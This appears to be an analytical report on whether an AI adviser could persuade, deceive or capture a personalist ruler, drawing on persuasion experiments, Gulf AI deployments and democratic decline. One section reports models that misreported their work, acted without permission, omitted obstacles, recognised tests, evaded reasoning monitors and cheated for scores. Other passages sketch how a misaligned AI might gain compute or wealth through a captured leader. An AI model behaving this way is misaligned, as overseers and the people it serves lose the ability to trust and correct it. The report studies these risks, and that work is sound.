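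The two studies seem to conflict on whether people want flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But that chatbot was much more flattering than typical models on the market, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, an AI could gain trust through moderate flattery but lose it by flattering too much. Dictators may tolerate more flattery than most people because they are used to it, though nobody has measured this.

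### How persuasive AI is compared with experts

Flattery mostly supports what a ruler already thinks, so an adviser with its own aims would sometimes have to change his mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an AI can change people's minds. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people from an online survey platform.

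In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without knowing which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade people by giving them information. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

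| Human persuaders | Change in attitude compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to various groups of people. At that success rate, the single ruler in the earlier calculation would be about four times as exposed as the state that requires three independent consents, rather than 25 times.

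The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

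Many of those claims were false, but participants were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether the conversation contained many false claims or few. A ruler's research staff could check the claims, but that would help only if he waited for the results before deciding.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

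Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading is less reassuring for a ruler than for a voter, because a ruler may sign an order an hour after the conversation, and the order remains in force after his opinion drifts back. He may also talk to his adviser every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

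### Slanted advice and public officials

Hackenburg and colleagues asked their AI systems to argue openly for a position. An adviser trying to capture a ruler would more likely slant advice that seemed neutral. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to this in 2025. They had Americans discuss political topics and divide a public budget with the help of a chatbot, which in some cases had a liberal or conservative slant. Participants who used a slanted chatbot tended to move towards its slant, even when they belonged to the other party.

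A slanted summary could be harder to resist, since the reader may not know there is anything to argue about. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* warns that a chatbot's summary can also influence which views an official thinks are the consensus, though this is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result.

Public officials do not always defer to software. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that pointed the other way, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. However, the civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. The algorithm in the experiments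 also only issued predictions, whereas a modern chatbot can answer objections.

### From survey participants to a ruler

None of these participants ran a government. A ruler has staff who can contradict an AI, years of practice at judging advisers, and far more to lose from a bad decision. Results for participants who knew a lot about an issue give a rough idea of how much such advantages help. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among more knowledgeable participants (5.4 points) than among less knowledgeable ones (7.0 points). A ruler probably knows a great deal about his rivals and much less about interest rates or vaccines, so he may be easier for an AI to persuade on technical questions.

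Rival advisers could try to offset the AI's influence by tilting their own advice the other way. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a human adviser who can predict what an AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the decision maker will consult it. For example, a defence minister might want the ruler to buy 100 tanks and expect the AI to recommend 80. If the ruler always consulted the AI and averaged the two figures, the minister would ask for 120 and get 100. If there were only an even chance of the ruler consulting it, a minister who wanted to minimise the average squared error would ask for 104. The ruler would then buy 92 tanks if he consulted the AI and 104 if he didn't.

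The minister can only partly correct the AI's influence, and only if he knows which direction it pushes the ruler. He has also stopped giving his honest estimate. If the ruler later compares the minister's figure of 104 tanks with an independent estimate of 100, the minister will look like the one who exaggerates.

An AI adviser to a dictator needs to persuade only one man, who reads political reports all day. The difficulty of changing public opinion, which sceptics of AI persuasion often point out, therefore matters much less in his case. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, for example, predicts that even with widespread use of AI, most people will still read little political news and lasting changes in opinion will remain rare.

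An adviser that talks to a ruler every day would also get to know him well, but it isn't clear how much this would help it persuade him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on tailoring messages to individuals. One study found that messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a large earlier study by Hackenburg and others found only small effects. Neither study followed a relationship that lasted for months.

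An AI could probably shift a ruler's view on matters where he has no firm opinion and nobody else is briefing him. The experiments give much less reason to think it could talk him out of something he cares about deeply, such as a war he has already decided to fight.

### Do current systems deceive their users?

There is evidence that leading AI systems sometimes deceive the people they work for, though most of it concerns how the systems report on their own work.

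In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests, and at times misreported what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

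Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, investigate the cause and train later versions by rewarding the correct behaviour. The problem did not go away completely. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for the next release, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

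Models differ widely in how often they cheat on a task to get a higher score, which is a related kind of dishonesty. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a comparison by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A ruler's choice of model could therefore make a large difference. However, these figures don't measure how often a model lies to its users, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

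Like the Soviet managers who filed false reports, an AI adviser that leaves an obstacle out of a report could do great harm without any plan to control the ruler. None of these tests found a model steering its users towards an aim of its own over months or years. A model with such an aim would have good reason to report honestly on routine work.

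## What a captured ruler would command: the Gulf monarchies and other personal regimes

An AI that could steer a ruler would gain at most what his state commands. Most personalist dictatorships command little, but Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and the Gulf monarchies of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have great wealth and plans for some of the world's largest AI data centres. The figures for money and warheads below are rounded outside estimates, and those for North Korea and Eritrea are little better than guesses because both governments publish almost nothing.

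| State | Money | Weapons | Computing power | Personal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yearly output of over $2 trillion | About 5,500 nuclear warheads, including retired ones | Modest; sanctions restrict purchases of the best American chips | High |
| North Korea | Output of perhaps $30 billion | About 50 nuclear warheads | Very little known | Very high, through a ruling party |
| Saudi Arabia | Output of over $1 trillion; a state fund of about $900 billion | No nuclear weapons; many American and European arms | Some AI centres running; 1.7 gigawatts planned for 2027 | High since 2017 |
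| UAE | Output of about $550 billion; state funds of well over $1 trillion | No nuclear weapons; modern imported arms | First 200 megawatts of a large campus nearly finished; 5 gigawatts planned | Fairly high, but shared with relatives and other emirates |
| Eritrea | Output of perhaps $2 billion | A large conscript army with mostly old equipment | Practically none | Very high; no national election since independence in 1993 |

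An AI that captured Kim Jong Un could threaten millions of people, but it could not run many copies of itself on North Korea's computers. Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki, faces fewer checks than almost any other ruler, yet capturing him would give an AI little more than a conscript army and a few mines. The Gulf states have no nuclear weapons, but they can buy chips, power stations and shares in AI companies, which would probably be more useful to a misaligned AI. How much of this a captured Gulf ruler could hand over depends on whether his relatives can stop him.

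### Royal families as a check

The political scientist Michael Herb explained in *All in the Family* (1999) why some Middle Eastern monarchies survived while others fell. In Egypt, Iraq and Libya, kings ruled through ministers from outside their families, and army officers overthrew all three. In most of the Gulf, the ruler's brothers, uncles and cousins ran the main ministries and the armed forces. This made it hard for outsiders to stage a coup. The relatives could also bargain with the ruler over posts and money, and replace him if he endangered the family. Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964, and Abu Dhabi's ruling family, with British help, replaced Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed in 1966.

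For decades the Saudi king also had to deal with three separate armed forces. Prince Sultan ran the defence ministry, Prince Abdullah the National Guard and Prince Nayef the interior ministry, and each built up his own following. To use force against one of them, the king needed at least the consent of the others.

Mohammed bin Salman dismantled this arrangement in less than three years. His father, Salman, became king in January 2015 and made him defence minister at 29. In June 2017 Salman dismissed Muhammed bin Nayef as crown prince and interior minister and made his own son crown prince. A month later, a new agency that answered to the king took over the interior ministry's domestic intelligence service and special forces. In November the crown prince's men detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Those detained included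 Abdullah's son Miteb, who lost command of the National Guard the same day.

Saudi Arabia is still a monarchy, but it now also fits the definition of a personalist dictatorship. Requiring several people to consent independently would help protect against an AI that had captured the ruler, but the crown prince has removed most of that protection. His father, the king, can still legally dismiss him, but the king is about 90, and the relatives who might have urged him to do so have lost their troops.

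### Brothers and emirates

The UAE has better formal protection. It is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family, and the seven rulers form its highest council. Important decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The ruler of Abu Dhabi, Mohamed bin Zayed, is president of the federation, and the ruler of Dubai, Mohammed bin Rashid, is prime minister. But Abu Dhabi has more than 90 per cent of the country's oil and helped to rescue Dubai from its debts in 2009, so the votes are not equal in practice.

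The president's brothers may be a more serious check. Sheikh Mansour is a vice-president and runs the Presidential Court, Sheikh Abdullah is foreign minister, and Sheikh Tahnoun is national security adviser. An AI adviser that persuaded the president to make a reckless alliance would probably have to get it past all three. However, nobody outside the family knows whether they have ever stopped him from doing what he wanted. In 2023 the president made his son Khaled crown prince of Abu Dhabi, although several brothers were available. He managed this smoothly, which may mean that his brothers cannot easily refuse him.

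Personal rule is therefore probably less complete in Abu Dhabi than in Riyadh. The difference matters less if the brothers and the prime minister all come to rely on the same AI.

### AI in the Emirati government

In June 2025, the UAE's prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026, where it would analyse decisions as the boards made them and give technical advice. As an advisory member, it presumably has no vote, whereas SKAI in Kazakhstan does.

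In April 2026 the government went further and promised to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and puts Sheikh Mansour in charge. The first four agents were more limited. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them as helping staff to check tax data, buy supplies, answer customers and fix computer problems.

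The system closest to high-level decisions is the Cabinet AI Advisor, which the Cabinet approved on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised assistants that assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects and compare the proposal with earlier Cabinet decisions. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that they then present a final recommendation. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. The official account, WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), places this second system within a "governed framework" but doesn't specify who must sign a decision before it takes effect.

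FedAI is the shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The platform itself does not make decisions. The Cabinet adopted it on 25 November 2026, and two days later the government named 17 partners for it.

| System | What it may do | Who supplies the models | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI System | Advise the Cabinet and federal boards | Not announced | Ministers and board members decide |
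| Agents in ministries | Carry out tasks and make some low-risk decisions, such as renewing documents | Commercial and open models, through shared government platforms | Depends on the risk |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Recommend a decision on each proposal and follow up how officials carry it out | Not announced | Ministers decide; sign-off on the issuing system is unclear |
| FedAI | Host and connect other systems | 17 partners | Depends on each system |

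The newspaper Emarat Al Youm lists the partners, which include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian model developer Cohere. Four of the 17 are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its offshoots Inception42, Presight and Core42. Sheikh Tahnoun, the president's national security adviser, controls G42, so he has a large interest in the systems that will advise the rest of the government. There's no sign that he has misused this position, but he would be better placed than most people to install the kind of secret loyalty Forethought warns about.

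FedAI will also host open models on government servers. This protects the state's secrets and means a foreign supplier cannot simply switch them off. The supplier also cannot see how the models behave, so Emirati staff would have to notice any misbehaviour themselves.

### What is left for people to approve

In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said that every federal AI agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions and reasoning, and that both people and AI systems audit the logs. He said the government had ruled out AI agents for about 30 per cent of services because mistakes there would be too harmful. He also called any agent's decision that affects a person's livelihood "a red line".

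The red line may be hard to keep. Mira, the government's new assistant for the public, will handle work permits from March 2027 (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Most people in the UAE are foreigners who need a permit to stay in their jobs. An agent could safely renew an undisputed permit, but a person would have to make any decision to refuse one, because a refusal would affect someone's livelihood.

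Ministers can also keep the right to approve a recommendation but lose the time to examine it. WAM (2026) reported that in May 2026 the government set a target of making complex decisions ten times as fast. A minister who now spends 50 minutes on a proposal would have five if the target applied equally to his reading time. The government also wants a 100 per cent improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions. This target can hardly refer to accuracy in the ordinary sense, because officials who already decide correctly more than half the time could not double that rate.

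The Cabinet AI Advisor draws on an approved list of sources, which should keep out forged reports and unvetted websites. But whoever approves the list has much of a gatekeeper's power. If he leaves out a human rights group or a foreign newspaper, none of the 32 assistants will mention its findings, and ministers may take the assistants' agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Two bodies that are supposed to review the same proposals also use the system. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* describes a council under Sheikh Mansour that examines draft laws and policies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. If the AI misses a problem at the council and again at the Cabinet, the Cabinet's review adds little.

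### Who controls the data centres?

Companies usually measure an AI data centre by the electrical power it can supply to its computers. Abu Dhabi's main project is a planned campus of 5 gigawatts, or 5,000 megawatts. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The first 200 megawatts are almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and should start running in 2026. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* cites an estimate that 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 Nvidia chips.

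Everything beyond the first phase of the campus is still only a plan. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that the full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now.

Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that officials now expect to spread the campus over several sites, with air defences and backup power, and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. These measures make sense against Iranian missiles, but they would also make the computers harder for anyone else to shut down if a misaligned AI were running on them.

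Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. The state's Public Investment Fund owned all of it until 1 November 2026, when the oil company Saudi Aramco took 49 per cent, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports. Aramco is hardly an independent check on the crown prince, because the state controls it and he also chairs the fund.

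Humain already runs some computing for Saudi ministries and companies, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, but most of its capacity is still to come. It aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that 100 megawatts are under construction at its new site in Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. An expanded order from Nvidia covers 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. An unnamed American client will get 50 of those megawatts, leaving 34 for Humain's own cloud service.

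The United States has a good deal of control over both programmes, because neither country can get the best chips without its approval. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Under a preliminary deal in May 2025, it could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, but only about 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. Humain won approval for 35,000 chips during the crown prince's visit to Washington later that year. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that the company expects to need 400,000 over four years, so the approval covered about 9 per cent of its needs.

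A captured ruler would therefore command much less computing power than stands on his territory. He could send soldiers to seize the rest, but Washington would presumably stop further chip deliveries. If new chips did twice as much work for the same power every two years, a seized 1-gigawatt cluster would after four years do only as much work as 250 megawatts of new equipment. An AI that persuaded him to seize the rest would gain a lot of computing power, but that power would shrink relative to newer clusters, and the United States would be hostile.

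An AI adviser might do better to use the ruler's money than his data centres. MGX, an Emirati state fund, was one of the first investors in OpenAI's American Stargate project, and Humain led a $900 million funding round for the video company Luma AI. An investor can ask for a board seat, early access to a model or a data centre in a particular country, and none of these requests would look like an attack. Foreign regulators and other shareholders could still refuse them.

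### Do these systems reach the ruler?

There is little evidence that an AI influences the Emirati president. Most of the announced systems serve ministries, and the Cabinet they advise mainly handles domestic administration. At the meeting that approved the AI Advisor, ministers also dealt with rules for driverless vehicles and an ecotourism policy. The president and his close relatives decide on war, alliances and the largest investments, and may do so without the Cabinet or its 32 assistants.

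The announcements are also poor evidence of real use. Ministers' performance ratings depend on how quickly they adopt AI, and staff training affects promotions. Officials therefore have reason to count as much as they can as AI use, and a ministry could easily relabel an automatic reply as an agent. Most of the reporting comes from WAM, the state news agency, or from The National, which belongs to a media group backed by Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the programme. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), several specialists say that the Cabinet's system will not replace ministers' judgement, but they belong to a government training programme.

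Some AI, however, works closer to the ruling family than the tax and procurement agents do. In September 2026 Sheikh Khaled, the president's son and heir in Abu Dhabi, chaired a meeting of the emirate's Executive Council at which an AI platform analysed proposals and wrote summaries. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that members could trace each output to its source documents. The council approved 12,000 nursery places by 2029 and a fertility programme. These decisions matter to many families, but influence over them would be of little use to a misaligned AI.

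The Presidential Court is a more important case because it is the president's own office. Zawya reported that Sheikh Mansour has told it to move 75 per cent of its services to AI agents within two years. The change will hardly affect the president's judgement if those services include only staff leave and citizens' petitions, but if they include sorting his papers and summarising his briefings, an AI would do much of the job that made Bormann powerful.

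### What disclosure would settle it

The government could answer much of this without revealing any secrets. It could say whether AI drafts or selects papers for the president, which model it uses, who can change the list of approved sources, and who must sign a Cabinet decision. It would also help to know how often the Cabinet rejects the AI's recommendations, although a low rate might mean either that ministers defer to the AI or that the AI has learned from past decisions what they will approve.

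To separate these explanations, ministers would have to record their own view of each proposal before they saw the AI's recommendation. The secretariat could then choose 100 proposals on which the AI disagreed with them, and show them the AI's advice on 50 picked at random. Suppose they changed their minds on 20 of those 50, and on 10 of the other 50 after ordinary discussion. The gap of 20 percentage points would be just over twice its standard error of about 9 points, which is fair evidence that the AI influenced them. It would be evidence of capture only if the changes also served an aim that the ministers didn't share.

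The control tower's logs could help outside auditors look for such an aim, if the logs cover the Cabinet's system and the Presidential Court as well as agents in ministries. The companies that supply the models could also publish how many accounts each government office has and how heavily staff use them. Heavy use by the Presidential Court would not prove that the president relies on AI, but almost no use would be good evidence that he doesn't. The exception would be if his staff ran an open model on their own computers, since the companies' figures would not include that use.

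## Personal rule in weakening democracies

Gulf rulers can buy the best American chips only with the US government's permission. An AI adviser that won over an American president could therefore influence far more computing power than one that won over an emir. Elected leaders usually face parties, courts and legislatures that can refuse them, but in some democracies these checks are getting weaker.

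### Measuring an elected leader's hold on his party

Many of the indicators used for dictators are of little use for elected leaders, who rarely have a private army or jail their generals. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) instead examines a leader's relations with the party that backed him. Its index covers the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 and has ten items. Eight concern the leader's career before he took office, such as whether he founded the party, how long he had belonged to it and which posts he had held for it. The other two are experts' ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the leader is portrayed as extraordinary.

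A latent-trait model again combines the answers into a personalism score. One of the best signs of personalism is that the leader founded his own party. A leader who scores one unit higher has about 12 times the odds of having founded his party, but only 1.7 times the odds of having once held office as an independent. In Venezuela, Carlos Andrés Pérez, who came from an old party, scores −1.34, and Hugo Chávez, who built his own, scores 2.55.

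Using facts from before the leader took office largely avoids the problem of hindsight, because nothing he does in power can change them. For the same reason, these facts cannot show whether he later gains power over his party. Only the two expert ratings can, and they suggest that leaders who founded their party become slightly more personalist with each year in office, while leaders whom a party chose do not.

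### The link with democratic decline

Personalism in democracies rose over the three decades. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz suggests that social media let politicians reach voters without a strong party, but she calls this a hunch.

The index also helps to predict democratic erosion, which Frantz and colleagues define as a fall of at least 10 per cent in a country's democracy score from the level the leader inherited. In the raw data, the yearly chance of erosion is 7.6 per cent under leaders who founded their party and 2.4 per cent under others. This is partly because party founders tend to win in countries where democracy and parties are already weak. After adjusting for that, the yearly chance is just over 1 per cent at low levels of personalism and about 2.2 per cent at high levels. Over eight years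 in office, the chance rises to roughly 8 per cent at low levels and 16 per cent at high levels, so most highly personalist leaders would not cause a fall of this size. The estimates depend on few people, since only 27 leaders account for all the erosion in the data.

In *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (2021), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that political polarisation increases after leaders of personalist parties win, but found no effect on citizens' support for democracy. Frantz's explanation is that voters who value democracy rely on their own party's politicians to warn them when a leader is damaging it, but politicians in a personalist party defend the leader instead.

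Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem project's annual report. The legislature's oversight of the executive had weakened in 19 of them, and impartial public administration in 21. Both changes can extend a leader's power, and losing impartial officials may also leave him with fewer people who will tell him he is wrong.

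### How the circle narrows

Viktor Orbán took control of his party, Fidesz, which he had helped found in 1988, before he took control of the Hungarian state. After he lost office in 2002, he had the party's rules changed so that he controlled who became a local leader or a parliamentary candidate, according to CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023). When he won a majority large enough to change the constitution in 2010, almost everyone in the party depended on him for their career. He used the majority to weaken the Constitutional Court and other bodies that could have restrained him. In 2011 the government cut short the term of the chief justice, András Baka, who had criticised its judicial reforms.

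Hungarian voters could still remove Orbán, and they did so in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a constitutional majority of its own. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) reports that Tisza then limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning. The limit applies to Magyar too, but Antena 3's *Peter Magyar schimbă constituția Ungariei* points out that any future two-thirds majority could repeal it.

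Magyar now has the same power to rewrite the constitution that Orbán had. In July 2026 his party, Tisza, backed an amendment to remove the president and four constitutional judges. Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* reports that Human Rights Watch compared the amendment to Fidesz's own methods, while Baka defended it as a way out of a captured state. Tisza also plans a more proportional voting system that would make it harder to win a majority large enough to change the constitution, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). That reform would be better evidence of restraint than a term limit aimed at a rival.

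In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele founded his party, New Ideas, to support his own rise to power. In 2020 he entered the legislature with armed soldiers to pressure legislators to approve a loan. His party won a majority the next year and, on the new legislature's first day, replaced the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional chamber. The new judges let him run again despite a constitutional ban on consecutive terms, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Frantz considers the country authoritarian from 2024 because the opposition could no longer compete fairly. Bukele is very popular and might have won a fair election too, but there is little sign that anyone in the state could now refuse him.

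Li and Wright (2023), in *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies*, argue that leaders of personalist parties are more likely to undermine impartial administration, partly because the careers of those around them depend on the leader. France is an exception. Emmanuel Macron founded a party that shared his initials, but Frantz notes that he gave high posts to people with relevant experience, and French democracy did not decline as democracy had elsewhere. A leader can evidently dominate his party and still have advisers who can contradict him.

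### The United States since 2025

Donald Trump did not found the Republican Party, but he had never held office for it before he became president. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse in government departments. That August he dismissed the head of the statistics bureau hours after it published weak employment figures. The same month his defence secretary removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had doubted that American strikes had destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. Any official preparing unwelcome figures would have noticed these dismissals, even though the administration gave other reasons for some of them.

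Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. Their measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. The country's overall score fell by 24 per cent in a year, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. These scores rely on experts' judgements, and experts who dislike Trump may have marked his government down. But the experts did not score everything lower, as they found that elections had hardly deteriorated. The data end before the midterm elections of November 2026.

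Some checks on Trump's power still worked. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a legal challenge continued. In February 2026 it ruled 6–3 that an emergency law did not let him impose tariffs. Republicans in Indiana's senate helped defeat a new electoral map that he had demanded. Such refusals may matter most when they come from a leader's own side. Political Wire quotes Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright as calling the ruling party's elites the most important bulwark against an elected leader who undermines democracy.

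The courts can also be slow or leave the president's action in place. Trump announced his main tariffs in April 2025, and they were in force for much of the ten months before the Supreme Court rejected their legal basis. In September 2025 a federal judge found that he had broken the law when he dismissed the inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them.

### Park Geun-hye and her confidante

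South Korea is a good test of whether democratic checks prevent an adviser from gaining control of a leader or only limit the damage. Park Geun-hye, who became president in 2013, had known Choi Soon-sil since the 1970s. Choi's father, the founder of a religious sect, had befriended Park after an assassin killed her mother. Choi held no public office, but Park's aides sent Choi confidential papers and drafts of speeches, and Park acted on her suggestions for appointments. Large companies also gave about 77 billion won (some $65 million) to two foundations that Choi effectively controlled.

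The first warning came in November 2014, when a newspaper published a leaked memo from the president's office claiming that Choi's former husband was meddling in government. Prosecutors dismissed the claims and charged the officials they blamed for the leak. One of those officials, a policeman, reportedly told investigators that Choi was the most powerful person in the country and Park only the third.

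On 24 October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had found drafts of Park's speeches on a tablet computer that Choi had used. Choi's role had taken more than three years to become public. Huge protests followed the report. On 9 December the National Assembly impeached Park by 234 votes to 56, with at least 62 members of her own party voting for impeachment. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed her on 10 March 2017, four and a half months after the JTBC report.

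Park had won a free election, led an established party and faced a critical press, but none of this had made her less susceptible to an old friend. These checks did limit what Choi could gain through her. The best-documented favours involved money, jobs and speeches, and there is no comparable proof that Choi decided questions of war or alliances. The relationship was at least close to capture, because Choi had interests of her own, but Park may have known more about them than she admitted. Choi was exposed partly because reporters found a computer she had left behind, and one case cannot show how many other confidantes escaped notice.

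### Chatbots in leaders' offices

Reporters usually have to request government records to find out what a chatbot has told a minister, but leaders sometimes volunteer the information. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* quotes him as asking what others had done and whether "we think the complete opposite". Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Asking for opposing arguments is sensible, though, and seeking a second opinion implies that he had already formed his own. Kristersson also led a minority coalition, so even if a chatbot had persuaded him, he would still have had to persuade parliament.

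In 2026, AlgorithmWatch asked the German government for the prompts that the chancellor and two ministers had given to chatbots in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in that role. Yet he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent an hour or two a day with one, mostly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He would ask it for two or three more ideas, think about them and try again, usually four or five times. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary*, the chancellery had not answered a request it received in January.

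In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven harmless questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, including one about which podcasts he should appear on. The government then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". In Switzerland, newspapers have described the government's chatbot, GovGPT, but AlgorithmWatch found no mention of it on official websites and had not yet made its planned formal requests there. These cases show that outsiders may be unable to find out whether a chatbot controls an official, even in countries with a free press and laws on access to information, though they don't suggest that any chatbot does.

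AlgorithmWatch also tested models on the kind of request an official might write. It had a model answer two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left politician and the other from that of Friedrich Merz, a conservative. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model favoured strong regulation in the first answer and warned against sweeping rules in the second, each time with medium confidence. The emails also described each office's worries, so the model may have responded to those rather than to the names. This was one example from a small set of tests, and similar changes to a request often had no such effect. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh advise officials to repeat a request with a different audience to see whether the recommendation changes.

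Albania's Diella, the most famous AI in an elected government, probably has little influence on the country's leader. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the system, which has a human-looking avatar, as a minister for public procurement. Its announced task was to rid government contracting of corruption rather than to advise Rama, and he kept formal responsibility for it. Someone who tampered with such a system could still do great damage.

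Hungary's case is less famous but closer to policymaking. Digi24's *Jocuri de culise* reports that Magyar's government used AI to process more than 23,000 public suggestions about its constitutional amendment after a consultation of only five days. At two minutes each, twenty people could have read them all in about a week. If nobody did, any objection the software left out would probably have gone unnoticed.

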